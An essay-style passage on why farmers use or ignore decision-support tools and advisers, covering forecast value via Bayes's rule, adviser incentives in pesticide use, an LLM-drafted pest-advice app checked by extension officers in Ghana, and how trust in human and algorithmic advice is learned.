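A payoff is flat only near the optimum, and a farmer further away can gain much more by adjusting. In *Production response and input demand in decision making*, Farquharson simulated wheat at Gunnedah in New South Wales using 90 years of daily weather and a range of soil nitrogen levels. The profit curves were flat near the top. But on a field with medium soil moisture and 75 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare already in the soil, one more kilogram, costing $1, brought in $2.50 in a very poor season, $4.60 in an average one and $7.10 in a very good one.

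Farquharson suggests that farmers choose a minimum return that makes up for the risk, and stop adding fertiliser when the next kilogram would earn less than that. A grower who wants a return of at least 100% and expects an average season would raise soil nitrogen to about 100 kilograms by applying 25 kilograms. For a very good season, the target rises to 135 kilograms, so the grower would apply 60.

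These figures conflict with Pannell's less than they appear to. If the extra revenue per kilogram falls smoothly from $4.60 at 75 kilograms to $2 at 100, the first 25 kilograms add roughly $55 of profit per hectare. Increasing the rate from there to the exact optimum adds less than $10. So advice is worth a good deal to a grower who would otherwise apply nothing, but little to one who already applies 25 kilograms. Growers don't know at sowing what the season will be like, although many split the application and decide on the second part after seeing some of the weather.

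When the payoff curve is flat, a farmer can reduce harm beyond the farm at little cost. Suppose each kilogram of fertiliser does a fixed amount of harm to a river. If the rate is cut slightly below the farmer's optimum, the lost return grows with the square of the cut, while the benefit to the river is proportional to the cut. On a curve as flat as the one for lime, a 10% cut would cost the farmer about 0.45% of the return. Advice to apply less can therefore be worth a lot to people downstream, even if it is worth almost nothing to the farmer and ignoring it is a sensible private decision.

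Yes-or-no choices don't have the same flat payoff, because there is no nearly right option between spraying and not spraying. *The Value of Information in Herbicide Decision Making for Weed Control* (Pannell, 1994) compared the two kinds of choice in a model of ryegrass control in Australian wheat. The farmer could use early rainfall, a rough guide to the coming yield, and a count of the weeds. With 400 weeds per square metre and a freely adjustable dose, both kinds of information together were worth $0.76 per hectare to a farmer who cared only about average profit, and about $6 to a strongly risk-averse farmer. When the same risk-averse farmer had to choose between the recommended dose and none, information about yield was worth up to $11 per hectare, or 15% of the expected gross margin.

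Weed counts, however, were worth less in the yes-or-no case. There were so many weeds that spraying paid in most years whatever the exact count, so counting them seldom changed the decision. Although Pannell assumed the counts were perfectly accurate, they were often worth less than the imprecise information about yield.

### When a forecast cannot change the decision

The action threshold for a yes-or-no decision such as spraying is the probability of disease above which spraying saves more than it costs on average. Suppose spraying costs C and avoids a loss of L if disease arrives. If the probability of disease is p, spraying saves pL on average, so it pays when pL is greater than C, and the threshold is C/L. If a spray costs $40 per hectare and avoids a loss of $200, the threshold is 40/200, or 0.2.

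A forecast matters only if it can move the farmer's probability across that line. How far it moves depends on where the farmer started and how good the forecast is. Let D mean that disease will occur and F be what the forecast shows. Bayes's rule gives

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(no D | F) = P(F | no D) × P(no D) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(F) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

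Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior is the farmer's belief before seeing the forecast, perhaps based on past seasons or neighbouring farms, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. The likelihood ratio is P(F | D) / P(F | no D).

Plant pathologists describe a forecast by its sensitivity (the share of fields needing treatment that it flags) and its specificity (the share of fields not needing treatment that it clears). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and that of an all-clear is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

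In *Are Bayesian approaches useful in plant pathology?*, Yuen and Mila apply these measures to a predictor for eyespot, a fungal disease of wheat. The predictor recommended a fungicide if more than 20% of a field's shoots had the disease early in the season. Of 58 fields, 41 needed treatment, so the prior probability that a field needed it was 0.71. The predictor recommended treating 28 of those 41 fields, but also 10 of the 17 that didn't need it.

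The likelihood ratio of "treat" is (28/41) / (10/17), or 1.16. It raises the odds from 41/17 to 28/10, a probability of 0.74. The likelihood ratio of "withhold" is (13/41) / (7/17), or 0.77, which lowers the probability to 0.65. The predictor would be useful only to a farmer whose threshold lay between 0.65 and 0.74. It was right in 35 of the 58 fields, whereas treating every field would have been right in 41.

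Better predictors can fail in the same way. Yuen and Mila consider one with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 9 and an all-clear divides them by 9. If the farmer starts with a probability of 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9, and an alarm raises them to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. If the farmer starts at 0.9, an all-clear lowers the probability to 0.5. Yuen and Mila doubt that such a predictor would help with very common or very rare pests.

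With a threshold of 0.2, the farmer with a prior of 0.9 still sprays after the all-clear. The table shows what this forecast is worth at other priors, assuming a spray costs $40 and an untreated outbreak costs $200.

| Prior probability of disease | After an alarm | After an all-clear | Cheapest policy without the forecast (average cost per hectare) | Average cost of obeying every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
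| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.002 | Never spray: $4.00 | $5.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Never spray: $20.00 | $9.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 | Either: $40.00 | $14.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Always spray: $40.00 | $30.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Always spray: $40.00 | $50.80 |

A farmer whose prior probability of disease is 0.9 loses an average of $10.80 per hectare by following this forecast instead of always spraying. The forecast is right nine times out of ten, but so is the farmer's own expectation of disease, and a missed outbreak costs five times as much as a wasted spray. A reviewer who believes that nearly all of an AI's recommendations are correct faces a similar calculation when deciding whether to check one.

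The table also shows that a forecast can be as useful for a fairly rare pest as for a common one. It saves $10.80 at a prior of 0.1 and $10 at a prior of 0.5. This qualifies the usual conclusion about rare pests. Hughes (2002), in *The application of decision theory in pest and disease management*, wrote that it is generally impractical to develop prediction systems for pests that occur very frequently or very infrequently, and Yuen (2006), in *Deriving Decision Rules*, expected wider acceptance for pests that occur about half the time. But a forecast is worth most when the prior is close to the action threshold, which is below one half if spraying is cheap compared with the loss. In this example, the forecast can change the decision at any prior from about 0.03 to 0.69, and the farmer should ignore it outside that range.

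A forecast can therefore be valuable in one district and useless in the next, even if it is equally accurate in both. Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, compare tests with identical likelihood ratios at priors of 0.05, 0.36 and 0.85, as might happen when a test developed in one region is used elsewhere. They measure how much each result is expected to change the user's probabilities. By this measure, an all-clear is most informative at the prior of 0.85, where it lowers the probability of disease to 0.53, but a farmer who sprays whenever that probability exceeds 0.2 would still spray.

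Real farms often have more than two options. Soybean rust, a fungal disease, reached the United States in late 2004, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set up a public website to track and forecast it. USDA Economic Research Service's *The Value of Plant Disease Early-Warning Systems* (2006) estimated what the forecasts were worth. For a representative Corn Belt farm, its payoff table covers three strategies:

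| Strategy | Profit with rust | Profit without rust |
|---|---|---|
| Spray preventively | $91,031 | $93,079 |
| Monitor, and treat if rust appears | $82,532 | $107,118 |
| Do nothing | $60,885 | $112,097 |

These figures imply that doing nothing is best if the probability of rust is below 19%, monitoring is best between 19% and 62%, and preventive spraying is best above 62%. A forecast that raised the farmer's estimate from 25% to 55% would be alarming, but the farmer should still monitor. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only about $1,500 to this farm if the farmer put the risk at 5%, compared with nearly $7,200 at 62%, where monitoring and spraying would otherwise be equally good choices.

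The USDA Economic Research Service estimated the system's nationwide value in 2005 at $11 million if it resolved a fifth of farmers' uncertainty about infection and up to $299 million if it resolved four fifths. The system cost less than $5 million. Rust did little damage that year, but farmers couldn't have known this in the spring, and the forecasts could save them from spraying when rust wasn't coming.

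### Spraying as insurance

So far the threshold has depended only on average costs. Many farmers would pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruined crop, just as people buy house insurance that costs more than the expected damage. If a grower minds the $200 loss as much as a guaranteed cost of $400, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If this grower starts with a probability of 0.6 and gets an all-clear from the forecast in the table, the probability drops to 0.14. That is below the threshold for a farmer who considers only average costs, but still above this grower's threshold, so this grower sprays despite the all-clear.

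*Perceptions of Risk, Risk Aversion, and Barriers to Adoption* (Gent, De Wolf and Pethybridge, 2011) argues that growers' perceptions of risk and their aversion to it can explain slow uptake of disease forecasts. The two may reinforce each other. AIR EP's *Farmers risk preferences* (2023) cites research in Michigan in which risk-averse farmers also tended to perceive greater risk. Such a farmer starts with a higher estimate of the probability of disease and treats the crop at a lower probability, so an all-clear forecast must reduce that estimate by more before the farmer decides not to treat. AIR EP notes that nobody knows how widely the Michigan finding applies.

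However, spraying is insurance only if it pays off in the years when the farmer most needs the money. In Pannell's herbicide model, the main risk was drought. A farmer who always sprayed also paid for herbicide in dry years, when there was little crop to protect and profits were already poor. This made income more variable, and with 200 weeds per square metre, the most risk-averse farmers in the model did better by never spraying than by spraying every year. Risk aversion also made information more valuable. Full information was worth roughly $6 per hectare to a strongly risk-averse farmer who could adjust the dose, with $5.24 coming from reduced risk and only $0.86 from higher average profit.

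Insurance is a more convincing explanation for spraying a fungicide against a disease that can destroy a good crop than for spraying a herbicide in a dry region. It's also easy to overuse, since almost any spraying looks rational if we assume the farmer fears loss enough. To test it, researchers would need to measure a farmer's probability estimates and attitude to risk separately from the spraying decisions they want to explain. This seems feasible, since Pannell found farmers remarkably good at giving probabilities for soil acidity. McRoberts, Hall and colleagues, in *Perceptions of disease risk*, propose a framework built around the farmer's own probability of disease and the cost of each kind of mistake. Gent and colleagues suggest including growers' probabilities in the recommendations themselves, which might also make growers trust them more.

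### What happens when people follow the forecasts

Field trials give the best reason to think that many farmers would gain from forecasts. *Reducing the use of pesticides by 50%* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis in *Communications Earth & Environment* that pooled 80 experiments from around the world, covering many crops and fungal diseases. They compared fungicide sprays on a fixed calendar with sprays timed by decision support systems. The systems controlled disease about as well as the calendar, or better. When they halved the number of sprays, disease incidence was never more than 5.1% above the level under the full calendar. Halving the calendar sprays without a forecast led to a much larger increase, so the benefit depended on choosing the right sprays to drop. An earlier synthesis of 67 experiments, *Comparison of Frequentist and Bayesian Meta-Analysis Models*, noted that individual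 evaluations showed such systems working but that an overall assessment was missing.

The argument that forecasts are useless for common diseases doesn't rule out these results, because the forecasts in these trials helped to decide when to spray. Growers usually spray on a calendar because they expect disease, but the risk in a given week can be moderate even if disease at some point in the season is almost certain. Suppose a grower makes eight weekly spraying decisions and there is a 90% chance of infection at some point. If the weeks were independent and equally risky, the chance in any one week would be about 25%, close to the 20% threshold where a forecast is most useful. An all-clear from the 0.9 predictor would lower that to below 4%, and the grower could safely skip that spray. Real weeks aren't independent, but dividing one decision into eight makes a forecast far more useful.

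The trials measured disease, but growers care about money. Halving a programme of eight $40 sprays saves $160 per hectare. If the extra disease cost 5% of the crop's value, close to the worst case in the meta-analysis, a crop worth $2,000 per hectare would lose $100, leaving the grower $60 better off. An orchard crop worth $20,000 per hectare would lose $1,000. The typical increase in disease was presumably smaller, but an orchardist may reasonably want more assurance than a wheat grower. The orchardist also doesn't receive most of the wider benefits of spraying less, such as less pollution and slower development of fungicide resistance.

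### How much non-use does this explain?

The argument best explains why farmers who were already close to the optimum ignored software that refined their input rates. It also explains why a farmer might ignore a single seasonal forecast of a disease that is nearly always present or nearly always absent. It fits McCown's view that many farmers could stop using a system without loss once they had learned from it. *The Use and Role of Predictive Systems in Disease Management* (Gent, Mahaffee and colleagues, 2013) concludes that growers seldom keep using disease forecasts directly, and that the systems work mostly by teaching people and improving advisers' recommendations.

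This explanation works less well for farmers who ignored advice on when to spray. If they were judging the risk well on their own, they would spray more in bad disease years than in good ones. Disease surveys in Britain suggest that they didn't. Hardwick, Turner and colleagues, in a paper from the same 2002 conference session as Hughes's, report that overall fungicide use stayed much the same although disease risk changed from year to year, which they took as a sign of routine spraying. Pietravalle and colleagues, in another paper from the session, point out that most crops escape most diseases in most seasons, and argue that very risk-averse crop managers overuse fungicides and reduce their own margins. Steady use could still be rational if the risk stayed above the threshold every year, but that would be surprising if most crops escape most diseases.

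The same surveys show that farmers did respond to some advice. Wheat growers moved their main fungicide spray to an earlier growth stage in 1994, about ten years after the research supporting the change, and oilseed rape growers made a similar move after only four years. A farmer needs to learn a better spray date only once, but has to consult a forecast every season. On 1,000 hectares of wheat, the $0.76 per hectare in Pannell's model comes to $760 a year, not accounting for the time the farmer spends counting weeds.

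We can't tell what share of non-use was reasonable without comparing the value of each system's advice with the number of people who used it. A fair guess is that low value explains much of the disuse of fertiliser-rate programs and less of the disuse of spray-timing programs. Whether farmers use spray-timing programs probably depends a good deal on what they believe about the forecast. The USDA Economic Research Service found that the value of its rust forecasts depended most on how accurate farmers thought they were. Yuen and Mila point out that farmers can't apply Bayes's rule to a forecast unless someone tells them its sensitivity and specificity. Without those figures, farmers have to judge the forecast by who recommends it.

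## Farm advisers and how credibility is earned, lent and misused

Few farmers know a forecast's likelihood ratio, but most have an adviser they can ask about it. *Agronomist–farmer knowledge encounters* (Ingram, 2008) cites a survey in which 96% of UK farmers used an adviser in 2002. Many of these advisers are agronomists, who inspect the crop and recommend varieties, fertiliser and chemicals. Independent agronomists charge by the acre, while commercial agronomists work for agrochemical companies and give advice as part of the sale.

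Ingram interviewed 31 agronomists and 16 farmers in England about how they made decisions. Many agronomists wouldn't name their clients, so she did not interview farmers together with their own agronomists, and an outbreak of foot and mouth disease kept her from watching them in the field. Each account therefore gives only one side of a relationship. The interviews show how much these relationships vary but not how common each kind is.

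### How a farmer comes to rely on an adviser

An agronomist visits a farm throughout the season and is often the first person the farmer talks to about changing a practice. Sutherland, Mills and colleagues (2013), in *Considering the source*, studied four advisory initiatives on farming and the environment in England. They found that trust depended more on how long a service had existed and how expert it was than on whether it was public, private or charitable. They expected that, in the short term, funding well-known agencies steadily would influence farmers more than giving contracts to new ones. Much farm software was funded by short grants, so it often disappeared around the time farmers might have started to trust it.

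Repeated visits also teach the adviser about the farm. Ploughing across a slope generally reduces erosion, but it isn't possible on every field. One of Ingram's agronomists asks what would happen if the farmer tried it, rather than recommending it outright, and drops the suggestion if the farmer explains why it can't work there. The farmer sees that the advice takes account of the field, and the agronomist learns something to use the next year.

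Then the farmer sees how the crop turns out. This is weaker evidence of good advice than it seems, because a clean crop after a fungicide makes the advice look good even if disease would not have arrived without spraying. Some farmers look for a better check, such as one in Ingram's study who hired two agronomists and compared their advice.

Advisers also risk losing business. Ingram's farmers talked about "sacking" agronomists who let them down. In *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025), pest advisers said that an adviser who gives poor or needlessly expensive advice loses clients and struggles to find new ones. A farmer can also stop using a program, but its developers may never find out why.

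Finally, the farmer can argue. One agronomist told Ingram that when a farmer wanted 20 or 30 kilograms more fertiliser than recommended, they would compromise. If either rate was about right, the compromise usually costs little, because the payoff barely changes near the best rate. Compromising probably also makes the farmer more willing to listen next time.

Many relationships are less equal. Some farmers hand over the decision entirely, and one agronomist boasted of never withdrawing a recommendation. Other farmers change the advice to suit themselves. One found the farm's nutrient budget too complicated, so they mixed all the fertiliser together and divided it by the area. Some farmers dictate the advice they want, and the agronomist supplies it.

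Ingram thinks partnerships are the best way for farmers to learn complex practices such as soil conservation. This is plausible, but she did not measure what happened on the farms, and she acknowledges that a partnership could work very well and still lead to more intensive farming if the farmer and agronomist both want the highest yield.

### FARMSCAPE: a simulator with an adviser attached

The FARMSCAPE researchers in Australia tried to bring a crop simulator into this kind of relationship. *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2009) looks back on 17 years of the work. The researchers first asked whether farmers would value simulations of their own paddocks if these were provided as a service instead of as software.

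The simulator, APSIM, estimates how crops, soil water and nutrients respond to weather and management. The team measured soil on the farmer's own fields and combined the results with local weather records. The farmer and adviser could then ask questions such as "What if we planted two weeks later?", see the likely consequences and make the decision themselves. In McCown's terms, this made the simulator a tool rather than a proxy for the manager's decision.

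Carberry and colleagues describe the case of Jamie Grant, a farmer near Dalby in Queensland. Grant wanted to plant maize, but the ground stayed wet until mid-October and Grant assumed it was too late. The researchers ran the crop simulator APSIM with the current soil moisture and the Southern Oscillation Index, an air-pressure measure used to predict rainfall. Simulated yields kept rising with later planting dates until the end of October. Grant changed the plan and harvested more than 7.5 tonnes per hectare. One good harvest does not validate a simulator, but the advice was valuable because it changed a decision in which a lot of money was at stake.

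Farmers also used APSIM for questions they could not answer from experience. A group near Grant wanted to know whether to add lucerne, a fodder crop, to their rotations. They had never grown it in that system, and their field trials were too short to show long-term effects. The team simulated five rotations over 100 years. A short lucerne rotation earned less than cereal or cotton rotations without it. Cotton followed by wheat earned the most on average but was the riskiest. The simulations did not settle whether to add lucerne, because nobody had yet measured how much it would improve the soil's structure.

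Researchers could not sit down with every farmer, so in 1999 they began to train and accredit commercial agronomists. Eight companies expressed interest, and the program selected four, which contributed money and staff. Their agronomists learned to monitor soil and weather, run APSIM, check the results and discuss them with clients. This gave farmers more reason to take a simulation seriously, because an agronomist they knew had run it and the accreditation gave some assurance that the agronomist understood it.

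By the time the training finished in June 2002, a group of agribusiness companies was planning a national web service. A farmer's usual agronomist would enter the data and interpret the results, and more highly trained consultants would run the simulations for a fee. Carberry and colleagues thought it was too early to judge any of this, and wrote that routine commercial use remained a goal.

Matthews and colleagues, who were developing farm software in Scotland, considered FARMSCAPE a clear success compared with other decision support systems. They also explained why few others copied it. Working with farmers in this way takes a lot of time and money and produces fewer journal articles, and conventional researchers may dismiss the results as lacking rigour. Funders are therefore wary of it. Some critics said that FARMSCAPE ignored farmers' research needs, but others rebutted this. A more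 persistent worry is that the farmers who take up such tools tend to be the most innovative. They may have managed well without a simulator, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the average farmer would respond.

The Scottish team's survey suggests such a service would have been hard to sell there. When asked how they would want a land use planning tool delivered, 36% of respondents chose a software product and only 10% chose an external consultancy. They typically mentioned paying £500 to £1,000, and at most £5,000. Matthews and colleagues note that only the top of this range is comparable to consultants' fees, and conclude that decision support lacks the credibility to be valued like a consultant.

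In Australia, the web service became Yield Prophet, which uses APSIM to estimate yields for a subscriber's own paddocks. The researchers developed and delivered it with the Birchip Cropping Group, a farmer-led research organisation in Victoria, so it too reached farmers through people they already knew. In 2009, McCown and colleagues still described its commercial delivery as a pilot. FARMSCAPE gives good reason to think that some farmers value a simulation of their own fields when someone they know helps them use it, but it is much less clear that enough of them would pay the full cost.

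### When trust outruns the advice

An adviser who visits often, knows the farm well and has the farmer's complete confidence can still give bad advice. One commercial agronomist told Ingram about pressing maize growers to plant by 10 May whether or not the soil was fit for planting. Ingram cites this as advice that encourages soil degradation. A grower who leaves such decisions to the agronomist might not notice the damage for years.

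The threat of being sacked doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, and may encourage it. An independent agronomist told Ingram that soil erosion would have to "stand out like a sore thumb" before agronomists mentioned it. They were afraid of annoying the client. When advisers compete for work, they can lose clients over failures that the farmer sees and cares about, but also for raising problems the farmer would rather not discuss.

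Loyalty adds to the problem because farmers often stay with an agronomist who changes employer. An adviser who moves from independent practice to a chemical distributor may therefore keep farmers' trust despite having a new incentive. Ingram found that independent and commercial agronomists were equally likely to have each kind of relationship with farmers, which suggests that a farmer can infer little from the relationship about who pays the adviser.

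It's sometimes debatable whether the trust is misplaced. The farmers in Sutherland and colleagues' study trusted services that seemed impartial or openly on the side of farming. *Using word clouds to present farmers’ perceptions of advisory services* describes a similar finding from another report that farmers were more likely to listen to agronomists, accountants and vets, who concentrate on improving the business, than to government staff and charities, whose advice might restrict it. Sutherland and colleagues warn that advisers on the farmers' side may point them to the environmental grants that are easiest to get instead of the measures that do the most good. Such advice serves a farmer who wants the money for the least trouble, but not the public, which pays for the grant.

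### Advisers who sell what they recommend

When governments stop providing free advice, farmers who can't afford a consultant may get it from companies that sell farm supplies. *Factors associated with farmers' use of fee for service advisors* (2021) lists this among the concerns about privatisation. A company that sells pesticides, for example, might recommend too many of them.

Evidence from Switzerland partly supports this. In *Does it matter who advises farmers?* (2020), which the food-systems platform TABLE summarises, Wuepper, Roleff and Finger surveyed 733 fruit growers dealing with an invasive fruit fly. Growers with public advisers were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures such as nets, while those whose advisers had ties to pesticide companies were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. The differences remained after adjusting for other characteristics of the growers,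 and the researchers judged that unmeasured differences were unlikely to explain the results. But growers chose their own advisers, and the comparison doesn't show which group controlled the fly better or made more money.

Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer found something different in California, where farmers must report their pesticide use to the state. They linked these reports to licensed pest control advisers and searched public sources for each adviser's employer. Their data covered about 592,000 crop-years (one crop on one field in one year) from 2012 to 2021. Sales advisers, who inspect fields for free and earn commission on chemicals, were involved in 59% of them.

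After adjusting for crop, county, year, farm size and other factors, the researchers found that farmers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide, and fewer of the expensive products still under patent, than farmers with independent advisers. They also compared the two groups on three measures of pesticide use for each of the ten most common crops. Farmers with independent advisers used more in 11 of the 30 comparisons, and farmers with sales advisers used more in three. The other 16 showed no clear difference.

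Earlier studies had found mixed results. A survey of Californian citrus and cotton growers in the 1970s found that those with sales advisers spent twice as much on pesticides, although the gap seemed to be closing. Two later surveys, of almond and cotton growers, found no significant difference.

Clients of sales advisers, however, used more adjuvants, which are additives that help a spray spread or stick. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California* puts the increase at 8.4%. People in the industry told Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer that commissions depend on profit and that adjuvants have much higher margins than pesticides. This suggests that commission influences advice, at least for a cheap product that clients are unlikely to question.

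The Californian study is far larger than the Swiss one, but it measured what farmers applied, which may differ from what their advisers recommended. Some farmers know about the commission and turn down sprays they think they don't need. The researchers also had no data on pests or yields to work out the right amount, so they couldn't rule out that both groups use too much.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Swiss researchers compared company advisers with public ones, whereas the Californian researchers compared two groups of private advisers, both of which need to keep their clients. An independent adviser earns nothing when a client sprays but can still lose that client after an outbreak.

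Fear of blame may matter more than commission. In California, farms with an adviser on staff, who earns no commission, used the most pesticide against insects and diseases, but no more herbicide than the clients of independent or sales advisers. Insects and diseases can get out of control quickly, while an adviser who underestimates the weeds can usually still deal with them later. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that staff advisers are more cautious because they could lose their jobs over an outbreak, whereas other advisers would lose one client among several. They are tentative because they had not predicted which group would be the most cautious.

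Fear of blame could lead an adviser to recommend unnecessary sprays even if commissions were banned. In the earlier example of a $40 spray and a $200 outbreak, the farmer's action threshold was a risk of 0.2. If an employer blames the adviser ten times as much for a missed outbreak as for a wasted spray, the adviser's own threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, the risk at which the expected blame is the same either way. When the risk is between 9% and 20%, the adviser is safer recommending a spray, even though the farmer would do better on average without it.

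### AI advice with a human signature

Many farmers have no adviser. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that most countries have one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, and predicts that tools combining AI with human advisers will fill some of the gap. It estimates that AI-assisted advice costs roughly $1 to $1.50 per farmer a year, compared with about $5 for conventional services. If AI is to reach farmers through advisers, the advisers have to be willing to use it.

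Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues studied what would make crop advisers willing to use AI tools. In a choice experiment, more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America compared tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. Cost and control of the data were among the strongest influences on their choices, according to the University of Vermont, whose researchers worked on the study. The advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input to more accurate ones that required extensive farm data. They also liked being able to edit the recommendations and check them in the field.

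Choosing an easier tool over a more accurate one may be sensible, since a small gain in accuracy is often worth little when the payoff changes little near the best decision. Advisers' wish to edit recommendations is harder to assess, because someone who knows the field can correct a bad recommendation but can also spoil a good one. Advisers also have an obvious interest in tools that don't replace them. The experiment recorded which tools they preferred, so we can't infer from it how well they would use them.

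An app in Ghana already gives advisers this role. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how farmers use it to report pests with photographs. A language model drafts advice using a database of approved pesticides, and an automated check looks for breaches of the rules. A local extension officer then approves or changes the draft. The farmer can see that an officer has verified the advice and can call the officer from the app.

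The researchers surveyed 36 farmers who had used the app. When asked whether knowing that an officer had checked the report made them trust the advice more, 34 agreed and two were neutral, for an average score of 4.5 out of 5. This is decent evidence that farmers value the officer's check. But 33 of the 36 also said they trusted the app's recommendations in general, and no comparison group received unverified advice. We therefore don't know how much the check added to their trust, or whether it made anyone more likely to follow the advice.

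We also don't know whether the officers' checks made the advice better. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of those changes involved the choice or dose of pesticide, such as adding a locally sold brand or the exact amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. These additions sound useful, but Li and colleagues assumed the officers' decisions were right. They counted the other 116 drafts as correct because the officers had accepted them, so the system would have scored 100% if the officers had approved every draft without reading it.

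The officers also sign off with less knowledge of the farm than a regular agronomist would have. The 30 officers in the survey supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each, so they can't know most of those farms well. To save time, the system can reuse advice that an officer approved for an earlier case with the same crop, pest and growth stage. In a simulation of 1,240 reports, it did so for 60%. Unless an officer also reviews the new report, the farmer is relying on a judgement made about someone else's field.

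The app may still be a big improvement for these farmers. Before they had it, two thirds had bought chemicals from a local shop without any advice, and even an imperfect, unchecked draft might have been better than that. To find out what the officers add, independent agronomists could grade the original drafts and the approved versions without knowing which was which. If the approved versions scored no higher, the officers would be making farmers trust the advice more without making it more accurate.

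## How trust changes after people see advice succeed or fail

A farmer who follows advice gets some evidence about the adviser when the crop comes in. Over the years, such evidence calibrates trust well only if cases come often, people find out the result soon enough to connect it with the advice, and they can tell bad advice from bad luck. Farms rarely meet these conditions, and neither do many offices where people review AI recommendations.

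### One harvest a year

Suppose a grower wants to know whether a seasonal forecast is right 90% of the time or only 70%, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each wrong one cuts them to a third (0.1/0.3). If the forecast is 90% accurate, ten typical seasons bring nine successes and one failure, which raises the odds to only 3.2 to 1. The grower needs about 25 seasons to be 95% sure. A reviewer who learned the true answer in 25 cases a day could be that sure after one day.

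Even this assumes the grower can see whether the forecast was right. If pests, weather and other accidents lead the grower to misjudge this in 30% of seasons, the 90% forecast would seem right 66% of the time and the 70% forecast 58% of the time. The grower would then need about 220 seasons to tell them apart.

A grower who sprays after a disease warning can't tell from a clean crop whether the warning was right, but if a forecast wrongly gives the all-clear, the disease is visible in the field. Growers therefore notice missed outbreaks more than false alarms they obeyed, so experience can make a forecast's all-clears look riskier than they are. Massfeller (2025) also notes in *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers' risk assessment* that outcomes lag behind decisions in managing plant disease.

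Some AI tasks have the same problem. An employer who rejects an applicant on a program's recommendation seldom finds out how that person would have done in the job. A benefits official may hear about a wrongly refused claim only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and may never hear about a wrongly paid one. Learning how far to trust an automatic transcript is much easier, because anyone can compare it with the recording.

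People can struggle to learn whose advice is better when luck plays a large part in the results, even if those results are frequent and prompt. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes work by Germann and Merkle on people who choose between a human and an algorithm to invest for them. The investors cared more about returns than about who produced them, but they found it hard to tell skill from luck and were slow to move to the better algorithm. Someone who looked only at their choices might have mistaken this for a dislike of algorithms.

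Familiarity can also change people's trust in a tool even when they learn little about its accuracy. In all four fields that Yu and Talwalkar studied, interviewees described viewing AI tools more favourably after more exposure to them, especially where their organisation had also adopted the tools. This may be because the tools proved useful, but people can also get used to a tool whose errors they never see.

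### Copying the neighbours in Warangal

When farmers can't interpret their own results, they may copy each other. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone did several years of fieldwork among cotton growers in Warangal, in southern India, and reported in 2007 that their seed choices followed local fads. A brand would become popular in one village and soon fall out of favour, while nearby villages preferred others. Stone found little sign that the popular seeds were better suited to the farmers' fields.

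Seeds were hard for farmers to judge because there were many brands, new ones quickly replaced old ones, and seed sold under one name did not always perform consistently. A brand might leave the market before a grower had seen it in both a wet year and a dry one. Stone called the result deskilling because few farmers were learning from their own fields, though they continued to learn from each other.

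In 2005 Warangal's farmers took up genetically modified cotton very quickly. The company behind the technology treated this as a sign that farmers had tested the seed and found it good. Stone thought it looked much like the earlier fads. That would make the seed's popularity poor evidence of whether it was good or bad. If forty farmers plant a seed because one neighbour had a good harvest, they are all relying on the evidence of one harvest. The same is true of an AI tool that everyone in an office trusts because a respected colleague does.

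Copying other people is sensible when somebody is testing the options. Most people can't test every seed or program themselves, and a farmer who copies a careful neighbour may do better than one who experiments badly.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, published by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, tested how people respond to seeing an adviser's results. In one task, participants used details from students' applications to predict how well the students would do in a business degree. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They forgave the human's mistakes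 more readily than the model's.

This is discouraging, because an algorithm that forecasts anything uncertain will sometimes be wrong, and long-term users will notice. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees suggested a reason for the double standard. When a person makes a mistake, colleagues can usually explain why, for example that the person skipped the necessary checks. An algorithm's mistake is harder to explain, so people may find it harder to believe that the mistake won't happen again.

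Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave everyone the same advice. Some participants believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from people. The first group moved their estimates further towards it (a higher weight of advice). The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

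The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, while many of Dietvorst's had. People may start with fairly high expectations of algorithms and react strongly when one falls short.

Later experiments, which Irlenbusch reviews, suggest several conditions that push people one way or the other:

| Condition | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Repeated feedback on the algorithm and the alternative | Aversion falls as people learn which one performs better |
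| Feedback on one's own errors | Managers who overrate their ability to recruit delegate more to a hiring algorithm |
| Time pressure | People lose confidence in their own forecasts and rely more on the algorithm |
| Giving up control | People underuse better advisers of both kinds, human and AI |

The last finding suggests that refusing to hand a decision to an algorithm is weak evidence of algorithm aversion if the person would also refuse to hand it to someone better qualified. In these experiments, feedback on performance increased reliance but rarely removed people's wish to stay in control.

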